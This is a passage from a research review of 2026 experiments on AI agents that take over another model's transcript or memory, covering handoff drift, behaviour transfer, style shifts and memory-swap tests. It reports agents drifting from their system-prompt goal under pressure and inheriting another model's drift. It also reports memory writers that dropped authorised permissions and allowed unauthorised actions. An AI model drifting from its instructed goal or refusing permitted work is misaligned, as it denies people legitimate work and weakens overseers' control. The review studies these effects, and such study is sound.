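The log lines did more harm to legitimate work than to security. By the third round, the executors carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer authorised requests than in the control, while unauthorised actions were only 2.7 points more frequent. Cerruti and colleagues could not identify which lines caused the writers to drop valid permissions. Repeated updating alone caused some of the loss, since the control also lost authorised actions in the purchasing tasks.

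This is an agent deferring to its own past only if "agent" means the whole system. Software composed the log lines from the executor's decisions, and the writer was a different model from the executor. The control changed the lines' content but kept their source the same. To isolate the effect of authorship, Cerruti and colleagues would have had to present the same lines as the work of the agent's colleague.

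Another of their experiments suggests that a colleague's lines would also have misled the writers. They generated purchasing histories in which an approver changed a permission, and varied only how many later messages from colleagues or other systems repeated the old version. The final memory allowed 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no such messages, 17.5% with two, and 13.4% with four. The writers tended to mistake any statement about a permission for a change to it, no matter who made the statement.

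In a transplant, this kind of error could be mistaken for commitment. Suppose the donor's memory file is updated after every order, and "used North for an urgent parcel" gradually becomes "North is approved for urgent parcels". The donor then keeps picking North because its file appears to require it. If the researcher copied the file before that change, the recipient would pick North less often than the donor, and the 30-point gap in the original example could come from a single rewritten line.

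## What models do when they continue another model's history

If agents gave little weight to histories they did not write, a model that took over another model's work would soon return to its usual behavior. In 2026, several groups measured what happens after a handoff, mostly because products now switch models mid-task to save money. In most of these experiments, the recipient gets the donor's whole transcript instead of notes, formatted as if the recipient had written it.

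### Taking over from a drifting agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents a job at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profits and ignore emissions, while messages from stakeholders urge it towards cleaner companies. At each step the agent's goal drift is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{opposite}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

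where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the prompt's goal and $B_{\text{opposite}}$ the money in stocks that work against it. An agent with everything in profitable stocks scores 0, and one that moves a quarter of its money into green stocks scores 0.25.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drifted over 30 steps of this pressure, while the newer models barely drifted. Menon and colleagues had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually named the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

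Qwen had resisted 30 steps of the same pressure on its own, but it gave in after reading a history in which another model had given in. If Qwen gave much less weight to text written by other models, it should have kept resisting. However, all the recipients continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the result may depend on peculiarities of that run.

The recipient also inherited the green stocks GPT-4o-mini had bought, so even a recipient that invests all its new money correctly scores above zero for drift until it sells them. Some of the drift came from an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the prompt didn't say that existing holdings must serve the goal too, and adding one line about this fixed the problem. Models made the same mistake with their own histories. In a version where the agent had to cut emissions first and pursue profits later, Qwen switched goals on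 time and wrote that two green stocks were dragging down returns, but kept them because it hadn't been told to sell.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a second task, in which agents ordered a hospital queue and had to put insured patients first. When models took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue as doctors see them, whereas stocks stay in the portfolio until an agent sells them. In any transplant experiment, whatever the donor leaves behind besides its memory, such as a portfolio, could also affect how the recipient behaves.

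### Whether a model's own history binds it more

Menon and colleagues suspected that a model's own messages might make it more likely to stick to a course of action than another model's messages would, partly because of Panickssery and colleagues' findings on self-preference. In their goal-reversal test, they had an agent pursue profits for 15 steps. They then rewrote the original system prompt, without announcing the change, to make the goal minimising emissions, and ran ten more steps. An agent counted as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal over those steps exceeded 0.8.

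Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched away from that goal at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet usually did too. In one run, the reasoning version wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate," and resolved to sell everything. It changed course because it treated the record as its own, so treating a history as its own doesn't always make an agent persist in the earlier behavior.

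The test didn't include a condition in which the same model read 15 steps of profit-seeking by someone else and then faced the same change of prompt. It therefore shows which models can stick to a consistent history despite a new instruction, but not whether having written that history makes a difference.

The takeover experiment is not a substitute, because its history violated an instruction that stayed in force, while the history here obeyed an instruction that later changed. This difference limits the comparison, but the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's drift and abandoned its own history immediately, the reverse of what Menon and colleagues suspected.

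Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, included each model's own history as a baseline. They ran every ordered pair of nine models, with model $A$ writing all turns of a conversation but the last and model $B$ writing the last. For each conversation, they took the difference between $B$'s score after $A$'s turns and its score after its own turns.

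In the CoQA benchmark, a model answers ten linked questions about a passage. Multi-IF adds rules about format and wording over three turns, and the last answer must satisfy them all. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 16 differed significantly from the baseline on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, where chance alone would produce three or four. Nine of the 16 differences on CoQA were gains, as were 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF. GPT-5-nano satisfied every rule in 33% of the Multi-IF conversations it wrote alone and in 46.5% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. But Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 43% to 35% when GPT-5-nano had begun the conversation.

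These scores are weak evidence of how much weight a recipient gives to foreign turns, because a recipient can gain by using good turns or by ignoring bad ones. On CoQA the passage stays in the context, so a model could reread it. Khraishi and colleagues think models sometimes stick to the earlier answers instead, for instance about which person a pronoun refers to.

They also split the average effect of each switch into separate contributions from the two models:

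$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{A,B}$$

Here $\alpha_A$ is how much $A$'s turns help the model that continues from them, $\beta_B$ is how well $B$ does on other models' turns compared with its own, $\mu$ is the average effect, and $\epsilon_{A,B}$ is the remainder. The formula accounted for 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF for model pairs not used to fit it.

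If a model generally distrusted foreign text, its $\beta$ should be low on both benchmarks, but the correlation of $\beta$ between them was only about 0.2, compared with 0.6 for $\alpha$. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, did worse after most other models' turns on CoQA but not on Multi-IF. With only nine models, the correlation is rough. $\beta$ is also a flawed measure of distrust, because a model that writes poor early turns will benefit from almost any other model's turns, which is probably why GPT-5-nano gained so much.

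### Adopting the donor's habits

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' habits as well as their task scores. A score alone doesn't show what the recipient took from a history. Each agent worked through a series of related tasks, one per session, such as buying six compatible products on a shared budget. The transcripts of earlier sessions stayed in the context. Another model took over about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the series.

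For any habit that can be counted, let $v_X$ and $v_Y$ be the averages for donor $X$ and recipient $Y$ when each works with its own history, and $v_{XY}$ the recipient's average when it works with the donor's. Choi and colleagues define the normalised shift as

$$\pi = \frac{v_{XY} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}.$$

A value of 0 means the recipient kept its own habit, 1 means it matched the donor, and a negative value means it moved away from the donor.

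When shopping, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per search query and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. With the larger model's history, the small one had a shift of 0.94. Its queries therefore averaged about 3.82 + 0.94 × 4.36 ≈ 7.9 words, roughly twice their usual length. Choi and colleagues also tried removing the donor's reasoning from the history, which left the queries and results in place, and replacing each session with a summary:

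| Recipient | Words per query with its own history | With the other's full history | With reasoning removed | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.8 | 7.9 (shift 0.94) | 5.7 (0.44) | 3.1 (−0.17) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.2 | 4.5 (0.85) | 5.1 (0.70) | 6.2 (0.46) |

Both edits reduced behaviour transfer, the adoption of the donor's habits, across shopping, travel planning and web search. Removing the reasoning halved the small model's shift, even though all the long queries were still there to copy.

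Using summaries changed more than the amount of foreign text. The summaries arrived in a user message that described them as a previous assistant's work. Qwen3.5-27B wrote all of them, so as a recipient it was reading its own prose about another model's sessions. The simplest explanation for the weaker shift is that summaries leave out most of the queries and reasoning a recipient could copy, so the weaker shift is poor evidence that recipients discount text labeled as foreign. Choi and colleagues also compared these recipients with agents that had their own full histories, not summaries. In web search, summaries made both Qwen models search more often, whichever model was the donor.

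Less imitation didn't always improve success rates. When the small model took over from the larger one, using summaries instead of the full history lowered its average success rate over the three kinds of task from 28.6% to 14.7%. When the larger model took over from the small one, summaries raised its rate from 23.7% to 29.9%.

A stronger donor's history usually contains more successes, which may help the recipient, but these successes don't explain the whole effect. Choi and colleagues kept only the cases in which the donor's history and the recipient's own had the same pattern of success and failure in every earlier session. The recipient's gain or loss still followed the difference in ability between the two models, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.93 before matching, although the effects were smaller. The matched histories could still differ in other ways, since two agents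 can buy the same correct product after very different searches.

Some habits are also harder to adopt than others. The small model ended 17% of its shopping sessions without buying anything, compared with 1% for the larger model. When the larger model continued the small one's history, its rate moved 80% of the way to 17%. The small model's rate moved only 13% of the way to 1% when it continued the larger model's history, even though its queries became almost as long as the larger model's. Completed purchases alone might have suggested that the small model gave the history less weight because another model wrote it. More likely, it could copy the phrasing but lacked the skill to complete the task.

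### The history restated in the recipient's own style

In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) changed the wording of a history while trying to keep its content. Tian worried that a company reselling access to AI models might answer the first turns of a conversation with the expensive model a customer pays for, then switch to a cheaper one. Tian trained a classifier to tell 11 models apart by their writing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four answers of a conversation, and another model wrote the fifth.

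The new answer was 6.52 logits closer to the first author's style than the same model's fifth answer in a conversation of its own. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the classifier's odds for the first author rose by a factor of about 680. The recipients were not copying sentences. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the recipient, masking the few phrases shared with the history left the shift unchanged.

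Tian then had open-weight recipients restate the donor's four answers in their own style before answering the same fifth request. This reduced the shift by 3.61 logits, or by 2.86 after a stricter exclusion of restatements that might have lost content. (The 6.52 is an average over all ten pairs of models and the 3.61 covers only the open-weight recipients, so dividing one by the other would be misleading.)

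The recipient may have returned to its own habits because the restated history was familiar, or because it imitates whatever style is in its context, which was now its own. Tian separated these explanations by having the history rewritten in the style of a third model. The recipient's answers then moved towards the third model, by 1.96 logits, or 1.14 under the stricter rule. The recipient had written neither version, so a preference for its own text can't explain the move.

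Tian measured the style of the answers but not the decisions in them, which limits what the result shows about transplants. The shipping agent could write exactly like its donor and still ignore the donor's experience with North. Nobody checked whether a recipient relied more on the content of the history once the wording was its own, which a control based on rewording would have to measure.

Tian describes the shift as decaying within one or two turns of the handoff but staying above zero up to the twelfth turn of the conversation. However, a preregistered test found a shift of 6.24 logits six turns after the handoff, nearly as large as the 6.52 immediately after it. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both show that the donor's influence outlasts the first few answers. When Tian replaced the donor's turns with the recipient's restatement after the handoff, most of the lasting shift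 disappeared in open-weight models. This suggests that the original turns were still affecting the recipient, which wasn't only imitating its own first altered answers.

Given a history by an open-weight model, open-weight recipients moved towards it by 6.8 to 12.9 logits, while two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved by 3.98 and only 0.21. Choi and colleagues excluded closed models because their makers don't expose the full reasoning, so the strong behaviour transfer they found may not occur in the models that many working agents run on.

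### Inherited transcripts that help or harm

A recipient can also use a foreign history too much for its own good. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a weak and a strong model from the same company share the repair of real software faults. The second model took over partway through with the first one's full transcript, a summary of it, or no transcript at all. The files the first model had edited stayed as they were in every case. The table gives the percentage of faults that the agents repaired:

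| Handoff | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | With full transcript | With edited files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

(The baselines vary from row to row because each covers only the tasks that were still unfinished when the switch came.)

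Ganz and colleagues found that dropping the foreign transcript helped both strong recipients and hurt both weak ones, and all four differences were statistically reliable. Opus, for example, would have done better if it had disregarded Haiku's transcript. If the recipients had ignored the transcripts, they would have done about equally well with and without them.

Much of Opus's loss came from Haiku's edited files rather than the transcript. Its success rate fell from 79.2% to 72.4% when it inherited only the files and a short message that a previous agent had worked on the task. Adding the transcript lowered the rate by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4 points to the files and 12.2 to the transcript. As with the inherited stock portfolio, someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole loss to the text, including the part caused by the donor's edits.

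The "tax" in the title is partly financial. Running Opus with Haiku's full transcript cost $1.61 per task, while discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku. The long transcript makes every later step more expensive because Opus has to process it again each time.

A recipient given a full transcript normally isn't told that the model has changed, so Ganz and colleagues also tried adding a message that told Opus a different model had done the preceding work. Opus's success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, compared with 72.1% on the same tasks with the transcript removed. One would expect an increase if the message made Opus rely less on Haiku's work, but the gain is small and they give no margin of error for it. They didn't try the message on a weak recipient, whose success rate should fall if it relied less on the transcript. Testing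 both cases would have been a better test than either alone.

The harm to strong recipients depends on the task. Ganz and colleagues measure success as the share of the gap between the weak and the strong model that a handoff recovers, which is similar in construction to Choi and colleagues' normalised shift. Opus recovered 47% of the gap in the software repairs and 86% in conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time. The second figure is higher because the weak model handed over before the job could have been finished.

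### Imitation without a measure of full weight

The strong imitation in these experiments shows that recipients do not, as a rule, disregard a history because another model wrote it. In the notation of the earlier worked example, the recipient's weight $w_R$ is well above zero. But a transplant depends on the ratio of $w_D$ to $w_R$, and a large shift doesn't establish that the two weights are equal.

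The normalised shift is scaled so that 1 is the donor's usual habit, but a recipient that gave the history full weight might not stop there. A shift of 0.94 therefore doesn't show that the recipient used 94% of the history. Some recipients went past the donor's habit. With DeepSeek's history, for example, Qwen3.5-4B had a shift of 1.59 in how often its reasoning stated a plan. To use an invented figure, if the small model would have used 9 words per query when treating the larger one's history entirely as its own, its actual increase of 4.1 words would be only 79% of the possible 5.2. It would then have discounted the history by about a fifth, despite a shift of 0.94.

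It is also hard to tell how strongly a model follows its own history, because a model that follows it behaves much as it normally would. A set of physics problems in the experiments by Choi and colleagues is an exception. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 44.9% of the later problems with its own history and 52.7% with that of Qwen3.5-4B, a much weaker model. DeepSeek's own history often contained answers cut off by the length limit. With Qwen's history, the share of later sessions cut off in this way fell from 15.2% to 6.3%. Most of the improvement came in cases where DeepSeek's own history included a cut-off answer.

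So a model's own record can keep it in a bad habit, much as another model's record can. The test used only 20 problem sequences, and it doesn't show which kind of record has the stronger effect, because the two kinds differed in content as well as in author.

Differences in skill would complicate the comparison even if the content were identical. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six other models continue the same 739 unfinished tasks from the same full histories, all written by GPT-5. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the tasks and Kimi K2 in 42.2%. A gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 on these histories would therefore reflect differences in both authorship and ability. Replacing Kimi K2 with GPT-5.4 would change the gap by about 16 points, even though neither model wrote the histories.

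## Experiments that moved stored memories between agents

Donor and recipient differ little in skill if every agent runs on the same model. Alisch and colleagues used one model for all the agents in their simulated social network, and in their main test they moved only the agents' notes, not their transcripts.

### Fifty agents and one unusual donor

The fifty agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. They started with different persona prompts and empty memories, and they had no task. Each could post on a public feed, send private messages or write in group channels, and each decided what to save in its own memory store. If nothing happened for half an hour, the software woke the agent.

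At scheduled checkpoints, the software archived every agent's persona prompt, memory store and conversation history. Alisch and colleagues could then rebuild a copy of an agent and test it outside the running world on 40 personality tasks, which produced 105 measurements.

For the transplants, they ran a separate world with a fifty-first agent whose persona was strongly authoritarian. They gave this agent's memory to twenty ordinary agents from the same world, and gave it the memory of each of those twenty agents in turn. The recipient always kept its own persona. They repeated both exchanges at up to ten checkpoints and averaged the results for each pair.

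The score is an agent's distance from the average ordinary agent across all 105 measurements. It is 0 at that average and 1 at the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached.

| Persona prompt | Memory store | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Ordinary agents score above 0 because they are scattered around their own average. The recipients of the authoritarian memory therefore moved

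$$\frac{0.604-0.187}{0.898-0.187}=\frac{0.417}{0.711}\approx 0.59,$$

or about 59% of the way from the ordinary population to the donor. By the same calculation, an authoritarian persona combined with an ordinary memory lies 53% of the way along. The memory transplant went farther in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037. Exchanging the agents' notes thus changed their test results at least as much as exchanging their persona prompts.

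The results also varied more between pairs in the persona transplants (standard deviation 0.075) than in the memory transplants (0.043). The persona transplants combined one persona with twenty different memories, while the memory transplants combined one memory with twenty different personas. Alisch and colleagues infer that the choice of memory matters more than the choice of persona.

### Restarting the world after an exchange

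Personality tests don't show how an agent behaves among others, so Alisch and colleagues also restarted the authoritarian world from its final state three times and let it run for 24 hours each time. In the control run, they re-imported every agent unchanged. In another run, the authoritarian agent kept its persona but received the memory store and conversation history of one ordinary agent, and in the remaining run that ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's.

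The agents write a short narration before they act or stop. Alisch and colleagues compared its wording with the narration of both agents in the control run, using a similarity score that gives more weight to distinctive words:

| Memory and history | Persona | Actions | Reads | Similarity to authoritarian control | Similarity to ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian (control) | 0 | 0 | – | 0.01 |
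| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary (control) | 49 | 52 | 0.01 | – |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 4 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the original world ended, so inactivity was normal for it by then. The ordinary agent that received its memory and history also did nothing for 24 hours, and all 45 of its narration turns were closer to the donor's than to its own in the control run. When the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's memory and history, all 43 of its narration turns were closer to the donor's, and it became active again, though much less active than the donor.

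The ordinary agent took 49 actions after the unchanged re-import, so the restart alone did not silence the agent. But each condition ran only once, and the model samples its outputs at random, so nobody knows how much two unchanged re-imports would differ. The 45 turns are also not independent, because each turn became part of the history for the next.

A bigger problem for a study of recognition is that the conversation history moved along with the notes. The recipient's context contained a long run of the donor's turns where its own turns would normally be. Choi and colleagues found that recipients of whole transcripts readily pick up the donor's habits, and a history of waking up and doing nothing is easy to continue. The recipient could have matched its donor's narration in every turn while paying little attention to the notes.

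In a further run, two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, swapped memories and histories but kept their own personas. Leonard's regular contact was an agent called Mary, and Jacquelynn's was Lakesha. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages, compared with 53 in the control. Of the 1,148, 37% went to Leonard's former regular contacts and 10% to Lakesha, who had received all of Jacquelynn's messages in the control.

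This is the experiment's best sign that a recipient treated a record as its own, because an agent that read the history as a stranger's would have had little reason to take up the stranger's friendships. But the history was again in the agent's own turns, so the result doesn't show that notes alone would have had this effect.

The exchange in the other direction was less complete. Leonard, now carrying Jacquelynn's memory and history, sent 272 messages, all to Mary. Leonard's account still followed Mary's on the public feed, so Mary's posts kept arriving. Leonard had previously replied in public but now wrote privately, in Jacquelynn's manner. The follow connection, like the stock portfolio in the hedge-fund handoffs, was outside the memory but still affected what the recipient did.

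Mary sent Leonard 574 messages in the control and none after the exchange. She began writing to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's memory. Alisch and colleagues say the relationship followed the transplanted state, but Mary sent Jacquelynn only 30 messages.

The researchers placed each recipient on a scale from its own control (0) to its donor's control (1), built in the same way as Choi and colleagues' normalised shift. Across the four transplants of memory and history, recipients moved on average 0.93 of the way in their choice between private messages and public posts, but only 0.32 in whom they contacted. One recipient overshot its donor's message rate, scoring 4.7 on this scale. The averages therefore come from only four, rather uneven cases.

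### Two readings of the missing 41%

In the personality tests, recipients stopped 41% short of the donor, possibly because they kept their persona. They may also have given the donor's memory less weight because it did not read like their own.

Suppose that memory accounts for a share $q$ of the difference between the donor and an ordinary agent, provided the agent treats that memory entirely as its own. If a recipient gives foreign memory only a weight $w$, it moves $qw$ of the way. The experiment found $qw \approx 0.59$, which fits any of these combinations:

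| Share due to memory at full weight, $q$ | Weight given to foreign memory, $w$ |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 0.59 |

The shortfall is due entirely to the retained persona in the first row and entirely to recipients discounting foreign memory in the last row.

The persona transplant shows how far a persona moves an agent, but it doesn't separate $q$ from $w$, because an ordinary agent's memory is also foreign to the authoritarian agent. That memory moves the authoritarian agent $qw$ of the way back towards the ordinary population, leaving $1-qw$ of the original distance. The observed 53% gives $qw \approx 0.47$, a second estimate of the same product.

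The two estimates disagree somewhat. This is expected because the score is a distance, so changes in different measurements do not simply add up. If persona and memory affected separate measurements by the same amount, each alone would move an agent about 71% of the way.

The recipients' own conversation histories could be a third reason for the shortfall. The archive included each agent's history, but the personality tests exchanged only the memory store. If the rebuilt recipients still had their old conversations in context, these would have reminded them of their usual behaviour and contradicted the new notes.

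Results from the restarted worlds weakly favour the persona explanation. Alisch and colleagues measured the emotions and personality traits that agents expressed in their writing. In the ordinary worlds, an agent's early personality scores predicted its average level of 199 out of 241 traits, but only 2 of 11 emotions. After the transplants of memory and history, recipients moved 86% of the way to their donors in emotions and 53% in traits. A general tendency to discount text written by other agents should have reduced both shifts, whereas a persona that mainly fixes traits would produce this pattern.

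But when Leonard and Jacquelynn exchanged persona prompts and kept their memories, their traits did not move towards each other at all. If the persona prompt held traits in place, exchanging it should have moved them. With four transplants of one kind and two of the other, the hint is weak.

### What the recipients could have noticed

All the memories came from the same model, so a recipient read text that its own weights had produced under another persona. This probably made foreign wording less noticeable than it would be between models from different companies, so a small discount in this experiment would not rule out a larger one elsewhere. The wording may still have been detectable, since a model's entropy is lowest when the reading and writing personas match.

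The single donor is a more serious limit. All twenty recipients received the memory of one authoritarian agent, whose personality test scores lay about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. Its notes may have been unusually easy to identify as somebody else's, or unusually forceful. Using twenty recipients helps to show that the result doesn't depend on one recipient's persona, but a milder donor might give a different result. Alisch and colleagues name donor variation as the untested factor.

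Names could also have revealed the transplant. Alisch and colleagues do not report changing names in the transplanted memories. The donor had lived in the same world as its recipients, so its notes could have mentioned a recipient as another person. An agent called Leonard that read "Leonard ignored my message" in its own memory would have a contradiction in its context, whether or not it recognised the writing style. How often this happened is unknown.

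The experimenters also don't report asking the recipient agents whose memories they held. A direct question would have caught the obvious cases, though not all of them, since models can respond to an inserted text without flagging it. Someone could also read the narration in the 88 turns, which might help because a similarity score for wording can't distinguish an agent that adopts its donor's outlook from one that repeatedly remarks, in its donor's vocabulary, that the notes are strange.

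The personality tests show that a recipient used the notes to answer questions about itself, which is closer to treating a record as one's own than recalling a fact would be. However, a text can also shift a model's answers when it isn't presented as the model's own, as the essays about Putin did when the user supplied them. The 59% shift shows that another agent's memory has a large effect, but not whether the recipients took that memory for their own.

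### Moving a memory to another kind of task

*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, uses "transplant" to mean moving memories between tasks. Agents collect experience on programming problems and then work on mathematics. Any improvement could come from the stored experiences or from how the memory system stores and retrieves them. The experiment varies these two factors independently, using five memory systems and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

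The effect of moving a memory design to mathematics depended on the design. Moving stored content gave little benefit over no memory when the agents could read the old experiences but not add new ones. The weaker model gained up to 15 percentage points from a transplant, and the stronger one up to 7.

The distinction between design and content also applies to transplants between agents. If the donor's software searches a large store for relevant notes and the recipient's loads only the latest few, the same file produces different contexts. The weaker model's larger gain, like GPT-5-nano's gains in the handoffs, may reflect its lower starting point rather than a greater tendency to treat the notes as its own.

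The experiment varies only design and content, so it does not isolate authorship. Content also had a limited effect, which points to a general difficulty. If a memory barely helps any agent, a recipient that discounts it will perform about as well as one that doesn't.

### How to read a table of writers and readers

Researchers can test for an effect of authorship more directly by having several models each write a memory of the same events, then having every model answer questions from every memory. The results form a table with one row per writer and one column per reader, and the diagonal contains the cases in which a model reads its own memory.

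A high score on the diagonal is not enough, because the model may simply write good notes or be good at answering questions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score when reader $j$ uses the memory of writer $i$:

$$s_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\delta\,[i=j]+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the quality of the writer's memory, $b_j$ is the reader's skill, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when writer and reader are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ is the own-memory advantage.

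In a complete square table, each model contributes one own-memory score, and it appears equally often as writer and as reader among the other scores. The quality of writers and the skill of readers therefore cancel when we subtract one average from the other:

$$\hat\delta=\bar s_{\text{own}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}$$

This works because every memory is supposed to raise the score, so if agents give less weight to foreign memories, all the off-diagonal scores fall. It would not work for the authoritarian transplants, because giving foreign memories less weight would lower the scores of ordinary agents with authoritarian memory and raise the score of the authoritarian agent with ordinary memory, and the two changes would cancel.

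### Better writers look like an own-memory advantage

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, write notes on 48 invented histories. Each history had 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Notes written by | Read by Llama | Read by Qwen |
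|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. Averaged over both readers, scores were 11.6 points higher with Qwen's notes than with Llama's, and the advantage of using one's own notes was only 1.7 points. Qwen's loss is the sum of these two effects (11.6 + 1.7), and Llama's gain is the difference (11.6 − 1.7). Qwen's loss alone would therefore overstate the discount on foreign notes.

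Even the 1.7 points may be noise. When Goyal and Ray express each loss as a share of the reader's score with its own notes, the average effect reverses and favours inherited notes by 1.5 points.

The difference between the writers seems to come mainly from what they left out. In a calibration test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. Goyal and Ray also had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style, which should have helped if unfamiliar wording were the problem. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's. The second result is hard to interpret because the rewriting covered only 42% of the intended notes and Llama often dropped the exact codes.

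The models also recorded the same histories as entries in a fixed format, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, which removes most of a writer's style. Accuracy was much higher than with notes, and the own-memory advantage was less than a tenth of a point. However, the readers also accessed these entries differently, so the comparison with notes doesn't isolate the effect of style.

### One strong model in the corner of the table

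Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, crossed three models on two memory systems. Mem0 stores facts extracted from a conversation, and Zep stores a graph of linked facts. The software retrieved the relevant facts without using a language model, so changing the reader did not change what it received. The percentages of correct answers come from 152 questions about one long conversation:

| Memory system and writer | Read by GPT-4o-mini | Read by GPT-6 Luna | Read by Opus 5.5 |
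|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, written by GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 83 | 84 |
| Mem0, written by GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 80 | 81 |
| Mem0, written by Opus 5.5 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| Zep, written by GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 45 |
| Zep, written by GPT-6 Luna | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Zep, written by Opus 5.5 | 66 | 71 | 87 |

Opus scored 11 points higher with its own Mem0 store than with GPT-4o-mini's, and GPT-4o-mini also scored 11 points higher with Opus's store. GPT-6 Luna did better with GPT-4o-mini's Mem0 facts than with its own. Subtracting the averages leaves an own-memory advantage of 0.7 points for Mem0, or about one question.

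For Zep the same calculation gives a larger advantage, 5 points, but almost all of it comes from the single cell in which Opus read its own graph. With only the other two models, the advantage is −0.5 points.

The formula assumes that a reader's skill adds the same amount whatever it reads, which is false here. Skill helps much more when the graph contains the answer than when it doesn't. GPT-6 Luna was no better than GPT-4o-mini on the two weaker graphs but 5 points better on the graph by Opus, which neither of them had written. Opus's lead on its own graph may be a larger instance of this effect. To test that, Peng would need another reader about as strong as Opus that had not written the graph. Each cell was run only once, so chance may also explain some of these differences.

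*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has a table of more evenly matched models. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash each organised a set of conversations into linked documents, then answered 1,540 questions from every set. A fourth model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, only read, so it is not in the square table.

| Written by | Read by GPT-5.6 Luna | Read by Gemini 3 Flash | Read by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
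|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0 | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.7 |

The models averaged 92.1% with their own memories and 92.7% with the others'. The 0.6-point difference amounts to about nine questions and may well be chance. Gemini did worst with the documents it had written.

However, these agents could look up the original conversations behind each document, so an agent that distrusted another model's summary could have checked the original and still answered correctly. When Fu and colleagues removed that access for another model, GPT-6 Luna, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 80.3%. Scores above 90% also leave little room to detect any effect of such distrust.

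The five comparisons give no consistent sign of an own-memory advantage:

| Kind of memory | Average with own memory | Average with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen notes | 42.4 | 40.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama and Qwen fixed-format records | 91.7 | 91.6 | less than +0.1 |
| Mem0 facts | 84.3 | 83.7 | +0.7 |
| Zep graph | 60.3 | 55.3 | +5.0 |
| Linked documents | 92.1 | 92.7 | −0.6 |

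These tables all measure recall, which is only part of what a transplant needs. The shipping agent could correctly answer that North delivered the parcel on time, whoever wrote the note, and still give that fact little weight in its next choice. The questions also concern conversations between other people or invented events, so the reader has no past actions of its own to recognise. The results make it unlikely that models read notes written by others much less accurately than their own, but they don't test whether a model treats a record of choices as binding.

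### A careful test of memories that barely helped

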